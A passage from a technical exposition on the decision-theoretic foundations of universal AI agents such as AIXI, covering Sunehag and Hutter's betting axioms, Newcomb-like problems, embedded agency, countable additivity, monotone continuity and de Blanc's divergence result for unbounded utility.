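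For a run of $T$ steps, the agent chooses between policies instead of single actions, and each policy has its own probabilities over complete histories. In the 2015 paper, Sunehag and Hutter write $p^j_i$ for the probability that policy $j$ produces history $i$. If history $i$ has total reward $x_i$, policy $j$ is worth $\sum_i p^j_i x_i$. They also conclude that, after conditioning on its history so far, an agent partway through the run chooses its policy for the remaining steps by expected total reward.

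In the 2011 paper, these probabilities depend on the agent's actions. The axioms alone also allow them to depend on the policy. For example, two policies might both press a left button first, after which one presses left again and the other presses right. The axioms let an agent give the first press a 90 percent chance of a reward under one policy and a 10 percent chance under the other, even though the reward arrives before the policies diverge.

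We can exclude this by also requiring that any history, complete or not, have the same probability under every policy that would take the actions in it. The probabilities for all the policies then together define a single environment. The chance of the next observation and reward is the probability of the history that includes them divided by the probability of the history without them. Weights on a list of environments satisfy this condition because each environment responds to actions already taken, not to plans.

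### One mixture environment, many sets of weights

The single environment that results from averaging a class of environments is called the mixture environment. If $h$ is a history, $\nu(h \mid \pi)$ its probability when policy $\pi$ acts in environment $\nu$, and $w_\nu$ the weight on $\nu$, the mixture $\xi$ is

$$\xi(h \mid \pi) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\, \nu(h \mid \pi).$$

A policy's value is the sum over complete histories of total reward times probability. Substituting the mixture and changing the order of the two sums gives a result that Hutter calls linearity:

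$$V^\pi_\xi = \sum_\nu w_\nu V^\pi_\nu.$$

The agent can therefore forget the list of environments and plan as if the mixture were the one real environment.

Hutter also proves that the best value in the mixture is at most the weighted average of the best values in the separate environments. On the plot of land, an agent that knew what was underground would earn 10, 4 or 4, for a weighted average of 7. The best policy in the mixture earns 6 because it pays 1 for the survey.

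Different weights can lead to identical choices, since only the mixture matters. Suppose an agent will press one of two buttons once, and each button yields 0 or 1. There are four deterministic environments, one for each way of assigning rewards to the buttons.

| Left yields | Right yields | Equal weights | Opposite weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
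| 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 0 |

An agent with equal weights thinks the buttons are independent. An agent with opposite weights is certain that exactly one of them yields 1. Both agents give each button a value of 1/2. If a 1 from the left button instead counts for 50 and a 0 from the right counts for −3, the two agents still agree on each button's value, because both give each button an even chance of yielding 1. A third agent, certain of a single environment in which each press is a fair coin toss, would also make the same choices.

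Yet the theorem attaches unique weights to the four environments, because it assumes an answer to every bet with four entries. One such bet, $(1, -1, -1, 1)$, pays 1 if the buttons would yield the same reward and loses 1 if they wouldn't. It is worth 0 with equal weights and $-1$ with opposite weights. But no difference between two policies in the one-press problem has this form, whatever rewards we attach to what the agent sees. The unique weights therefore mean something only if someone could open the machine afterwards and settle bets on what was inside.

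A second press distinguishes the three agents. One policy presses left first, then presses left again if the reward was 1 and right if it was 0. This policy is worth 1.5 with opposite weights, because the first press reveals the rewards of both buttons. It is worth 1.25 with equal weights and 1 if each press is a coin toss. More steps give the agent more ways to act on what it learns, so its choices reveal more about the weights. But choices among policies can determine only the mixture environment, however long the run, so no task can distinguish two sets of weights that produce the same mixture.

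This happens on a much larger scale in AIXI's own theory. Sunehag and Hutter point out that the prior of Ray Solomonoff, the founder of the theory of universal prediction, can be described either as a belief that some unknown deterministic program generates the observations or as a mixture over a far larger class that includes random environments. An agent using this prior acts the same way under either description.

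### If the choice of policy is evidence

The rule $\arg\max_i \sum_j p_j R_{ij}$ uses the same weights $p_j$ for every policy. This makes sense if the choice of policy neither affects which environment is real nor gives evidence about it. For example, choosing to sweep the landing is no evidence of whether the house has an open stairwell. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, call this kind of model dualistic, because the agent is separate from the environment, which has no information about the agent except its actions. They consider the model accurate for a program playing chess or Go, but often false for agents in the real world.

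The standard counterexample is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box contains \$1,000, and an opaque box contains either \$1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already put \$1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

Let the two environments be "full" and "empty". Taking one box has the value vector $(1{,}000{,}000,\ 0)$, and taking both has $(1{,}001{,}000,\ 1{,}000)$. The second vector minus the first is $(1{,}000,\ 1{,}000)$, a sure profit, so an agent that satisfies the axioms takes both boxes whatever its weights. But if the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, one-boxers average \$990,000 and two-boxers average \$11,000. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case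 Robustness* (2026) describes the dilemma as a conflict between dominance and expected-utility maximization.

We can also describe the same problem with the environments "predictor right" and "predictor wrong". The vectors are then $(1{,}000{,}000,\ 0)$ for one box and $(1{,}000,\ 1{,}001{,}000)$ for both. With fixed weights of 0.99 and 0.01, the rule recommends one box. The axioms are the same in both descriptions and don't determine which one to use. With this description, the rule recommends one box at any accuracy above 50.05 percent, so the predictor only has to be slightly better than chance. Everitt and colleagues make the same point about more ordinary predictors, such as employers judging whether an employee is trustworthy.

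Decision theorists have two main ways to choose the weights. Everitt and colleagues write $s$ for a hidden state that may influence both the agent's action $a$ and what the agent observes. Causal decision theory weights the states by $P(s)$, whichever action the agent is considering. Evidential decision theory uses $P(s \mid a)$, which treats the action as evidence about the state. In Newcomb's problem, an agent following causal decision theory takes both boxes, while an agent following evidential decision theory takes only one. In a 2009 survey of philosophers that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4 percent favored taking both boxes and 21.3 percent favored taking one.

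Neither theory does better in every case. In Everitt and colleagues' second example, a parasite makes people fond of cats, and the agent must decide whether to pet a kitten. Suppose petting is worth 1 and having the parasite is worth $-10$. If 30 percent of those who pet kittens have the parasite and 10 percent of those who don't, evidential decision theory assigns petting a value of $1 - 3 = -2$ and abstaining a value of $-1$. An agent following it therefore doesn't pet the kitten, even though its choice has no effect on whether it has the parasite. An agent following causal decision theory does pet the kitten. Everitt and colleagues judge a theory by how much utility its decisions obtain, and conclude that neither theory is the final answer.

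Both theories can be extended to agents that act repeatedly. Causal decision theory has one natural extension. Evidential decision theory has two, because the agent can treat either its next action or its entire future policy as evidence, and the two can recommend different actions. Suppose the agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it before any kitten appears. An agent that treats only its next action as evidence sees the doctor. An agent that treats its whole policy as evidence reasons that it would refuse any kitten it met, takes this as a sign that it is healthy, and stays home.

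In another variation, the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. Both evidential agents avoid looking, because they would take both boxes once they knew the contents, and the predictor would have foreseen it. In the plot of land example, by contrast, a free survey could never hurt. A causal agent is indifferent to looking, but before the prediction it will pay \$300,000 for a contract that fines it \$2,000 for taking both boxes. With the contract, it takes one box and ends up with about \$700,000, whereas an evidential agent gets \$1,000,000 without one.

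How we split up a mixture matters here, although it made no difference in the button example. Everitt and colleagues show that two models can agree on every observable probability and still lead a causal agent to act differently. In Newcomb's problem, we could remove the hidden state and make the box's contents depend randomly on the action, with the same probabilities as before. The causal agent would then take one box. The change doesn't affect evidential agents. How to divide uncertainty between hidden states and chance was an open question when they wrote.

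### If the environment responds to the policy

An environment can also react directly to the policy. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors et al., 2021) gives the example of self-driving cars. If a car chose at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively, and other drivers didn't know which it had chosen, careful driving would probably look better. But once other drivers know that thousands of cars always drive carefully, they cut those cars off, which makes careful driving slower and less safe.

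Bell and colleagues model such cases as Newcomblike decision processes, in which the next state and the reward depend on the agent's policy as well as on its action. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability $q$ with which the agent takes one box. Taking one box earns an average of $10q$ and taking both earns $5 + 10q$, so for any given $q$, taking both is better by 5. But the policy as a whole earns

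$$q \cdot 10q + (1-q)(5 + 10q) = 5 + 5q,$$

which is highest when the agent always takes one box.

The argmax rule can handle this if we widen the definition of an environment. Let environment $j$ be a way of responding to policies, and let $R_{ij}$ be what policy $i$ earns given that response. Each policy still has a value vector, and the theorem still gives weights, as long as the choice of policy is not evidence about which response is real. Bell and colleagues note that an ordinary Markov decision process is enough if the predictor forecasts the action with fixed accuracy and the agent can't randomize unpredictably. That case corresponds to the table with "predictor right" and "predictor wrong".

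Unlike in Hutter's setting, deterministic policies are no longer always good enough. In the Death in Damascus problem, Death will wait in whichever of two cities he predicts the agent will choose. With Bell and colleagues' numbers, the agent earns 10 if it avoids him and 0 otherwise. An agent that goes to Damascus with probability $q$ earns an average of $20q(1-q)$. Always choosing either city earns 0, while tossing a fair coin earns an average of 5. In an ordinary environment, a random policy is worth the average of the deterministic policies it mixes, so it can never beat the best of them.

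It also matters whether the agent evaluates whole policies or single actions. Many learning algorithms estimate the value of each action under the current policy and increasingly take the action that looks best. Bell and colleagues prove that if such an agent's estimates become accurate and its policy settles down, it must settle on a *ratifiable* policy, one whose actions are all best given that the agent is following it. In their Newcomb problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, which earns 5 even though 10 was available. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to toss a coin, so an agent that usually takes the action that looks best and explores ever more rarely can't settle. Learners that assign values to whole policies avoid the loss in Newcomb's problem because they compare 5 with 10 directly.

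*Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) widens the definition further to include environments that contain a working copy of the agent. One runs its copy at every step to compute what the agent would have done if all its past rewards had been zero. When Newcomb's problem is set up as an environment with a copy of the agent, the best strategy is again to take one box.

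### Agents that are part of their environment

The premise of fixed weights is harder to defend when the environment contains copies of the agent or others closely similar to it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says Newcomb-like problems arise when the world contains several parts that resemble the agent, so that the world is no longer a simple function of one agent's action. It also notes that a Bayesian agent that knows its own source code should know what it will do, which makes it hard to say what it would mean for the agent to compare its options.

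Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, replace environments with *universes*, each of which describes the agent's own behavior along with everything around it. For a single decision, let $w_\lambda$ be the weight on universe $\lambda$, and $\lambda(a)$ the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in that universe. When the agent considers $a$, it conditions on it, and the weights become

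$$w_\lambda(a) = \frac{w_\lambda\, \lambda(a)}{\sum_{\lambda'} w_{\lambda'}\, \lambda'(a)}.$$

If every universe gives $a$ the same probability, $\lambda(a)$ cancels and the weights don't change. Otherwise each action has its own set of weights.

Suppose an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The agent gives equal weight to a universe in which both cooperate and one in which both defect. If it keeps those weights fixed, cooperating is worth 1.5 and defecting is worth 3. If it conditions on its own action, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 1. Meulemans and colleagues defend the second calculation, which is evidential decision theory, arguing that similar agents behave similarly in similar situations. They also prove that a prior favoring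 simple universes makes an agent expect such similarities, since a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents.

The argument is strongest for exact copies, because their actions match. For weaker correlations, the kitten problem arises. If the agent's universes link petting a kitten to the parasite, the same conditioning gives the agent a reason not to pet the kitten.

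AIXI can't reason about copies in this way. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) characterizes it as a Cartesian dualist, an agent that believes it acts on the world from outside and that nothing in the world can overwrite its policy. AIXI is also harder to compute than any environment it considers, so those environments don't include a world containing a second AIXI. The paper reports positive and negative results for a variant, joint AIXI, that applies one universal prior to actions and observations together. Meulemans and colleagues instead use a construction called a reflective oracle to enlarge the class of universes so that it includes universes containing agents like their own.

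## Infinitely many environments

The cleaning robot had to allow for three houses, but a designer who wants one agent for every task needs a much longer list. Sunehag and Hutter let it include every *computable* environment, meaning one that a computer program could simulate. This class is infinite but *countable*. A program is a finite string of symbols, so we can list all programs, shortest first, and number the environments 1, 2, 3 and so on. Without the restriction to programs, no numbered list could include every environment, because each infinite sequence of coin tosses defines a different one.

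Having infinitely many environments matters only if the run has no end. Over ten steps, with finitely many possible actions, observations and rewards, deterministic environments can differ in only finitely many ways. We could group them by what they do in those ten steps and use the theorem for finitely many outcomes. Without a last step this fails, since two environments can agree for a million steps and then differ.

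With infinitely many environments, a bet on which one is real has infinitely many entries, and its weighted sum may not converge. Suppose the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Each entry of the bet $(2, 4, 8, \dots)$ adds 1 to the sum, so the sum is infinite. For $(2, -4, 8, -16, \dots)$, the running total alternates between 1 and 0. We therefore have to decide which infinite lists count as bets, and that choice affects what kind of probabilities the axioms produce.

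### Vanishing bets and bounded bets

Sunehag and Hutter consider two main spaces of bets. The first, $c_0$, contains the lists whose entries tend to zero, meaning that for any positive threshold, only finitely many entries exceed it in size. The second, $\ell^\infty$ (read "l-infinity"), contains the bounded lists, whose entries all stay within some fixed limits. The bet $(1, 1/2, 1/3, \dots)$ belongs to both spaces, $(1, 1, 1, \dots)$ only to $\ell^\infty$, and $(1, 2, 3, \dots)$ to neither. In both spaces, two bets are close if the largest gap between their matching entries is small.

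The four axioms carry over almost word for word. The published theorem says that for any agent satisfying them there is a function $f$ that gives each bet a value, such that

$$\{x : f(x) > 0\} \;\subseteq\; Z \;\subseteq\; \{x : f(x) \ge 0\}.$$

This function is linear, so the value of a combination of bets is the same combination of their values. It is also continuous, so bets that are close together have nearly equal values, and it never gives a negative value to a bet that cannot lose.

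With finitely many outcomes, every such function is a weighted sum. With infinitely many, Sunehag and Hutter conclude that the result depends on the space of bets. An agent that answers all bets in $c_0$ has countably additive probabilities, but the axioms guarantee only finitely additive ones if it answers all bets in $\ell^\infty$.

To see where the difference comes from, let $p_i$ be the value of a ticket that pays 1 in environment $i$ and nothing elsewhere. For any bet $x$, let $x^n$ be the bet with the same first $n$ entries and zeros from then on. Since $x^n$ combines finitely many tickets, its value is $p_1x_1 + \dots + p_nx_n$. If $x$ is in $c_0$, the largest entry missing from $x^n$ shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. The bets $x^n$ then approach $x$, and continuity gives

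$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} p_i x_i.$$

If $x$ is $(1, 1, 1, \dots)$, however, $x^n$ differs from $x$ by 1 in every environment after the $n$th, no matter how large $n$ is. Continuity therefore doesn't require the value of $x$ to equal the sum.

Countable additivity means that the probability that one of an infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. Finite additivity requires this only for finitely many events. The usual example of the difference is a random positive integer, with every integer equally likely. *On rereading Savage* (2021) notes that no countably additive probability can describe this. The probabilities must sum to one, but the sum would be infinite if each integer had the same positive probability, and zero if each had probability zero. A finitely additive probability can give each integer probability zero and the whole set probability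 one.

### An agent that considers only the long run

An agent could value a bet at the long-run average of its entries, the limit of $(x_1 + \dots + x_n)/n$ as $n$ grows. Some bounded lists have no such limit because their averages keep oscillating, but by the Hahn-Banach theorem the rule can be extended to all bounded lists. Such an extension is called a *Banach limit*.

A single entry has no effect on a long-run average, so every environment has weight zero. The agent would accept a bet that loses a million in each of the first billion environments and gains 1 in each later one. Its choices also depend on how we number the environments. The bet $(1, 0, 1, 0, \dots)$ has an average of 1/2, but if we renumber the environments so that two 1s come before each 0, the same bet has an average of 2/3. Under a countably additive prior, renumbering doesn't change a bet's expected value, because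 each environment keeps its weight.

Sunehag and Hutter use a similar agent as an example, one that accepts every bet whose Banach limit is at least zero. This agent violates their sure-profit axiom. The bet $(1, 1/2, 1/3, \dots)$ wins in every environment, but its limit is zero, so the agent would also take the other side and lose in every environment. A tie-breaking rule fixes this. When the Banach limit is zero, the agent accepts the bet exactly when the sum of $2^{-i}x_i$ is at least zero. All four axioms then hold, and every environment still has weight zero in $f$.

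A less extreme agent could average the two rules:

$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{long-run average of } x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i 2^{-i}x_i.$$

It satisfies the axioms without any special treatment of ties and gives every environment a positive weight, but these weights add up to only 1/2. The other half is assigned to the tail of the list rather than to any particular environment.

One objection to such agents is that an opponent can exploit them with infinitely many bets. *A foundation for probabilistic beliefs with or without atoms* (Mackenzie, 2019) cites this argument for countable additivity, along with a related one about dominated choices. Suppose the agent that uses only long-run averages is offered a series of bets, where bet $i$ gives it $2^{-(i+1)}$ whatever happens but loses it 1 if environment $i$ is real. Each bet has a positive long-run average, so the agent accepts them all.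 In every environment, it then gains a total of 1/2 from the fixed payments and loses 1 on one bet, for a net loss of 1/2. The combination axiom doesn't prevent this, because applying it repeatedly covers only finitely many bets.

### Why vanishing bets are too few for policies

We could avoid the tail by allowing only bets in $c_0$. In *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, Sunehag and Hutter do this for an agent that guesses which program generates a sequence. They assume that the reward for any guess tends to zero as the true program's index grows. They describe this as treating later programs as harder and harder to guess, and add that the assumption isn't strictly necessary.

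Requiring value vectors to be in $c_0$ is a severe restriction for policies. A robot that gets a reward of 20 in every house has the value vector $(20, 20, 20, \dots)$, which is not in $c_0$. The agent could still compare two policies if their difference were in $c_0$, but for many pairs it isn't. Suppose one policy presses a left button first, another presses a right button, and both do nothing afterwards. Infinitely many programs give a reward of 1 for left and 0 for right, since a program can do this on the first step and anything later. The difference between the two policies is therefore 1 in infinitely many environments, so it does not tend to 0, as $c_0$ requires.

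Sunehag and Hutter offer a larger space that keeps countable additivity. Choose positive numbers $u_k$ that tend to zero, and allow every bet for which $u_kx_k$ tends to zero. All bounded bets qualify. The distance between two bets now scales the gap in environment $k$ by $u_k$, so $x^n$ again approaches $x$. This restricts the prior, because continuity now requires $\sum_k p_k/u_k$ to be finite. With $u_k = 1/k$, weights of $2^{-k}$ are still possible, but weights of $1/(k(k+1))$ are not, since $\sum_k 1/(k+1)$ is infinite.

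They also propose measuring each policy against the best that any policy could do. Suppose total rewards are never negative, and let $V^*_\nu$ be the highest value that any policy achieves in environment $\nu$, which they assume is positive and finite. The ratio $V^\pi_\nu / V^*_\nu$ is then between 0 and 1 for every policy, even if the values themselves grow without limit along the list. If the weights $w_\nu$ satisfy $\sum_\nu w_\nu V^*_\nu < \infty$, every policy has a finite weighted value, and

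$$\sum_\nu w_\nu V^\pi_\nu = \sum_\nu p_\nu \frac{V^\pi_\nu}{V^*_\nu}, \qquad p_\nu = w_\nu V^*_\nu.$$

For example, suppose the best value in environment $k$ is $2^k$. An agent that scores policies by their full reward, with weights proportional to $4^{-k}$, makes the same choices as one that scores them by the fraction of the best possible reward they achieve, with weights of $2^{-k}$. If the weights were the same, the two criteria could lead to different choices.

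If the best values have an upper limit, any summable weights on full rewards translate into summable weights on fractions of the best values. The reverse translation is guaranteed to give summable weights only if the best values have a lower limit above zero. For example, if the best value in environment $k$ is $2^{-k}$ and the weights on fractions are also $2^{-k}$, the corresponding weights on full rewards are all 1, and their sum is infinite.

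The fractions are bounded, but they need not tend to zero. This version therefore has the same problem with the tail as $\ell^\infty$.

### A gap in the proof for vanishing bets

The result for $c_0$ also needs an extra assumption. The finite proof used a small ball of sure profits to show that $Z$ has an interior. This argument still works in $\ell^\infty$, where every bet within 1/2 of $(1, 1, 1, \dots)$ wins at least 1/2 in each environment. It fails in $c_0$, because the entries of every bet tend to zero, so an arbitrarily small change can make some of them negative. The proof separates the interior of $Z$ from the interior of $-Z$, so it establishes nothing if both are empty.

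Sunehag and Hutter don't discuss this case in either 2011 paper, but we can construct an agent that falls into the gap. The construction uses a *non-principal ultrafilter*, which classifies every set of environment numbers as either large or small. Exactly one of any set and its complement is large. The overlap of two large sets is large, any set containing a large set is large, and every finite set is small. The axiom of choice implies that such a classification exists but doesn't provide an explicit example.

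Fix one such division. Let the agent accept a bet $x$ in $c_0$ if the set of environments with $x_k \ge 0$ is large, and let it be willing to reject $x$ if it accepts $-x$. All four axioms hold:

- *Completeness.* If the set with $x_k \ge 0$ is small, its complement is large, and $-x$ wins everywhere in that complement. The agent therefore accepts at least one of $x$ and $-x$.
- *Symmetry.* This holds by the definition of rejecting.
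- *Combination.* If $x$ and $y$ are acceptable, neither loses on the overlap of two large sets, which is large. No positive combination of them loses there either.
- *Sure profit.* If $x$ wins in every environment, the agent accepts it. It doesn't accept $-x$, which avoids a loss only on the empty set.

Suppose that summable weights described this agent's choices and that some environment $j$ had positive weight. Consider a bet that pays 1 in environment $j$ and loses $\varepsilon/2^k$ in every other environment $k$. Its weighted sum is positive for small enough $\varepsilon$, so the weights imply that the agent accepts it. But the bet avoids a loss only in environment $j$, and a set with one member is small, so the agent refuses. Every weight must therefore be zero. The theorem's two inclusions still hold with $f = 0$, but then they exclude nothing.

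The agent cares only about the tail of the list of environments, where the payoffs of every bet in $c_0$ converge to zero. It is therefore indifferent between all bets in $c_0$, and the axioms don't settle much of how it chooses between them.

Requiring $Z$ to be closed repairs the proof. $Z$ is closed if any bet that acceptable bets come arbitrarily close to is also acceptable. If $x$ is a sure profit, then $-x$ is not acceptable, so closedness implies that some ball around $-x$ contains no acceptable bets. By completeness, every bet in that ball is rejectable, so the rejectable set has a nonempty interior. By symmetry, $Z$ does too, and the rest of the proof works.

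The ultrafilter agent fails this requirement. Let $y^n$ be the bet that loses $1/k$ in each environment $k$ up to $n$ and gains $1/k$ in each later one. The agent accepts every $y^n$, because each loses in only finitely many environments. As $n$ grows, these bets approach $(-1, -1/2, -1/3, \dots)$, which loses in every environment, so the agent refuses it.

With finitely many outcomes, the agent had probabilities even without closedness, which only settled ties. In $c_0$, whether the probabilities exist depends on closedness or some similar condition.

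### Monotone decisions

For bounded bets, Sunehag and Hutter add a condition to exclude agents that care about the tail. They call an agent *monotone* if, for every bounded bet $x$, there is a number $N$ such that the agent makes the same decision on $x$ as on every $x^n$ with $n \ge N$. A monotone agent can therefore decide any bounded bet from some finite part of it. They prove that a monotone agent's choices fit a list of summable weights, and repeat the definition and the result in their 2015 paper.

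Read literally, the condition also excludes agents that it should allow. Let the weights be $p_i = 2^{-i}$ and consider the bet $(-1, 3, -3, 3, -3, \dots)$. Its running totals are

$$-\tfrac{1}{2},\quad \tfrac{1}{4},\quad -\tfrac{1}{8},\quad \tfrac{1}{16},\quad \dots$$

The agent refuses $x^1$, accepts $x^2$, refuses $x^3$, and so on forever. The full bet is worth exactly zero, and no decision on it can match all the later decisions.

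The same thing happens with any prior that gives infinitely many environments positive weight. If all the weights are positive, let $t_i$ be the smaller of $p_i$ and $p_{i+1}$, set $t_0 = 0$, and let

$$x_i = (-1)^i\,\frac{t_{i-1} + t_i}{p_i}.$$

Every entry has absolute value at most 2, and the running total after $n$ environments is $(-1)^n t_n$, which alternates in sign as it shrinks to zero. If some weights are zero, the entries in those places are set to zero and the formula applies to the rest. Read this way, the condition allows only agents that ignore all but finitely many environments, which rules out AIXI.

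The problem arises only for bets whose weighted sum is exactly zero, so we can require agreement only on the others. If a bet's weighted sum is positive, its running totals are positive from some point on, and likewise for negative sums. Every agent with summable weights therefore meets this requirement.

The amended condition still excludes the agent that gives half its weight to the long-run average. To this agent, $(-2, 1, 1, 1, \dots)$ is worth $\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(-1 + \tfrac{1}{2}) = \tfrac{1}{4}$, so it accepts the bet. If we replace all entries after the $n$th with zeros, the long-run average drops to zero and the total is negative, so the agent refuses every shortened version of the bet.

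### Arrow's monotone continuity

Economists had met the same problem in Savage's theory. Savage's axioms guarantee only finitely additive probabilities, and he wrote that he knew of no argument for requiring countable additivity. *On rereading Savage* recounts that even Andrey Kolmogorov, whose standard axioms of probability include countable additivity, thought it almost impossible to explain what the requirement means empirically. *Clarification of some mathematical misunderstandings about Savage's foundations of statistics, 1954* (Wakker, 1993) argues that the probabilities in Savage's model cannot be countably additive.

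The usual remedy is an axiom of *monotone continuity*, which Villegas introduced in 1964 for comparisons of likelihood and Kenneth Arrow later stated for preferences. In Arrow's version, suppose the agent strictly prefers bet $x$ to bet $y$, and we replace every entry of $x$ from environment $n$ onward with a fixed reward $c$. For any $c$, the agent must still prefer the altered $x$ to $y$ if $n$ is large enough. The same must hold if we alter $y$ instead.

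When $y$ is the zero bet and $c$ is zero, this is close to the amended monotone condition. It assumes a strict preference, so it doesn't apply to the alternating bet if the agent is indifferent to ties.

Arrow called the axiom a "harmless simplification almost inevitable in the formalization of any real-life problem" (quoted in Mackenzie), but it has a substantial consequence. Because $c$ can be any number, even a penalty of a billion must stop affecting the preference if it applies only in environments late enough in the list. An agent designed to guard against remote disasters might reject that, although the axiom doesn't fix how late those environments must be.

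Villegas proved that a finitely additive probability representing an agent's comparisons of events is countably additive exactly when those comparisons satisfy monotone continuity. Later theorems build on this result. Neth adds a version of monotone continuity for preferences to the weaker axioms described earlier and obtains a unique countably additive probability. Kopylov (2010), in *Simple axioms for countably additive subjective probability*, replaces two of Savage's axioms with a modified version of Arrow's monotone continuity axiom. *Disappointment concordance and duet expectiles* (2024) notes that monotone continuity has also been used to make every prior countably additive in models where an agent has several.

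Theories that start from comparisons of events need conditions that can exclude a prior over a list of environments. Villegas's theorem on the existence of probabilities assumes that there are no *atoms*, events of positive likelihood that cannot be divided into less likely parts that still have positive likelihood, but such a prior consists entirely of atoms. Mackenzie allows atoms if, for each one, we can sort a collection of less likely events into three groups, each at least as likely as the atom. Weights of $2^{-i}$ don't meet this condition, because the first environment has weight 1/2 and only 1/2 remains for all three groups. They also fail his alternative condition, which requires an event without atoms to be at least as likely as its complement. Sunehag and Hutter need neither condition because their agent responds to bets with numerical rewards, which give much more information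 than comparisons of which event is more likely.

*Binary Relations in Mathematical Economics* (2020) states monotone continuity for ordered groups, so we can apply it directly to bets. In one form, if a sequence of acceptable bets falls entry by entry towards some bet, that bet is acceptable too. Adding this condition to the four axioms gives countable additivity for all bounded bets.

To see this, scale $f$ so that a guaranteed 1 is worth 1, and let $T^n$ be the bet that pays 1 in environment $n$ and every later one. As $n$ grows, the value of $T^n$ falls towards some number $\delta \ge 0$, the weight the agent gives to the tail alone. Suppose $\delta$ is positive, and subtract $\delta/2$ from every entry of each $T^n$. These new bets still have positive value, so the agent accepts them all. They fall entry by entry towards a bet that loses $\delta/2$ in every environment. By the new axiom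 the agent must accept this sure loss, which the original axioms forbid. So $\delta$ is zero. If no entry of $x$ is larger than $b$ in size, then $x$ and $x^n$ differ in value by at most $b$ times the value of $T^{n+1}$. This bound shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, so $f(x)$ is the weighted sum.

The axiom also closes the gap in $c_0$, at least if we use the 2011 requirement that the agent accept every bet that cannot lose. Suppose acceptable bets $z^n$ approach $x$, and drop enough of them that each remaining $z^n$, after renumbering, is within $2^{-n}$ of $x$. Let $y^n$ be $x$ plus, in each entry, the largest absolute difference between $x$ and any $z^m$ with $m \ge n$. Each $y^n$ is at least as good as $z^n$ in every environment, so it is acceptable, and the sequence falls towards $x$. By the axiom, the agent must then accept $x$, so $Z$ is closed.

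### When rewards have no upper limit

So far, either the policies' values have been bounded or the weights have shrunk fast enough to offset the values' growth. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) proves that with an unbounded utility function, the weights in a prior over all computable environments can't generally shrink fast enough.

He considers an agent whose utility depends on its whole infinite sequence of perceptions. The agent gives every computable environment a positive probability, and some program can compute a positive lower bound on that probability from the environment's description, such as $2^{-i}$ for the $i$th program. Utility is unbounded above, and for any target, a program can find a finite string of perceptions that guarantees at least that much utility. Under these assumptions, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined.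 If utility is also unbounded below in the same way, the expected utility is always undefined.

De Blanc shows that probabilities with a computable lower bound cannot shrink fast enough to offset the growing utilities. Let $B(n)$ be the largest number that any of the first $n$ programs outputs when given the input 0. Some short programs run for a very long time and produce enormous numbers, so $B$ exceeds every computable function infinitely often. For each $n$, there is an environment that runs the program producing $B(n)$ and then supplies perceptions whose utility is at least $B(n)$. We can compute the environment's description from that program, and hence a lower bound on the environment's probability. For infinitely many $n$, this bound is at least $1/B(n)$, so the environment contributes at least 1 to the expected utility. The total therefore cannot be finite.

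Observation doesn't solve the problem either, because the environments in the proof can match everything the agent has seen so far and supply the enormous utility later, no matter how long the agent has been running.

Those environments ignore the agent's actions, so they cancel when we subtract one policy's values from another's, as Sunehag and Hutter's axioms do. But we can change each environment so that it gives reward only if the agent's next action is to press the left button, and build a matching one for the right button. If utility is never negative, the difference between a policy that presses left and one that presses right then has infinitely many terms of at least 1 and infinitely many of $-1$ or less, so its sum has no definite value.

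The version with $V^*$ avoids infinite sums by not using the kind of prior de Blanc assumes. If the best values grow as in his proof, any weights $w_\nu$ with a computable positive lower bound make $\sum_\nu w_\nu V^*_\nu$ infinite. We can choose summable weights $p_\nu$ on the fractions, but the corresponding weights $w_\nu = p_\nu / V^*_\nu$ shrink too fast to have a computable positive lower bound.

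De Blanc suggests four other ways to avoid the problem. One is to let utility depend on something other than perceptions, in which case the theorem doesn't apply and the result depends on the utility function. Another is to use a utility function that no program can compute. His example is the length of the shortest program that generates the perceptions, which is unbounded but has a finite expected value. A third is to use fewer environments. The fourth is to use a bounded utility function, which he writes may be the simplest solution. An earlier paper, *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), found that in its setting, expected utilities with a computable utility function converge exactly when that function is bounded.

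Reinforcement learning often satisfies this bound because discounting keeps the total of bounded rewards bounded. Savage's axioms also imply that utility is bounded, as *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2015) states the theorem. Kopylov's version allows acts with an unbounded range.

A bounded utility function gives every policy a finite value, but there may still be no best policy. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give an example with a single known environment. The agent may press a button at any time, and only the first press earns a reward, which is $1 - 1/t$ at step $t$. Without discounting, pressing one step later always earns slightly more, so no policy is best, and an agent that waits forever earns nothing.

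They show that an optimal policy exists if utility is *continuous*, meaning that two histories have nearly equal utilities whenever they agree for long enough. The button example violates this, because a history in which the agent waits a million steps and then presses is worth almost 1, while the history in which it never presses is worth 0. A discounted sum of bounded rewards is continuous, since the rewards after step $t$ count for less and less as $t$ grows. Wyeth and Hutter assume finitely many possible actions and perceptions. Every continuous utility function on infinite histories is then bounded, so de Blanc's divergence cannot occur either.

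## Adding bets together, and what counts as reward

The combination axiom requires an agent to accept any sum of positive multiples of bets it finds acceptable. Sunehag and Hutter defend the axiom in two sentences, but some agents that look sensible violate it while satisfying the other three axioms.

### Three acceptable bets and a sure loss

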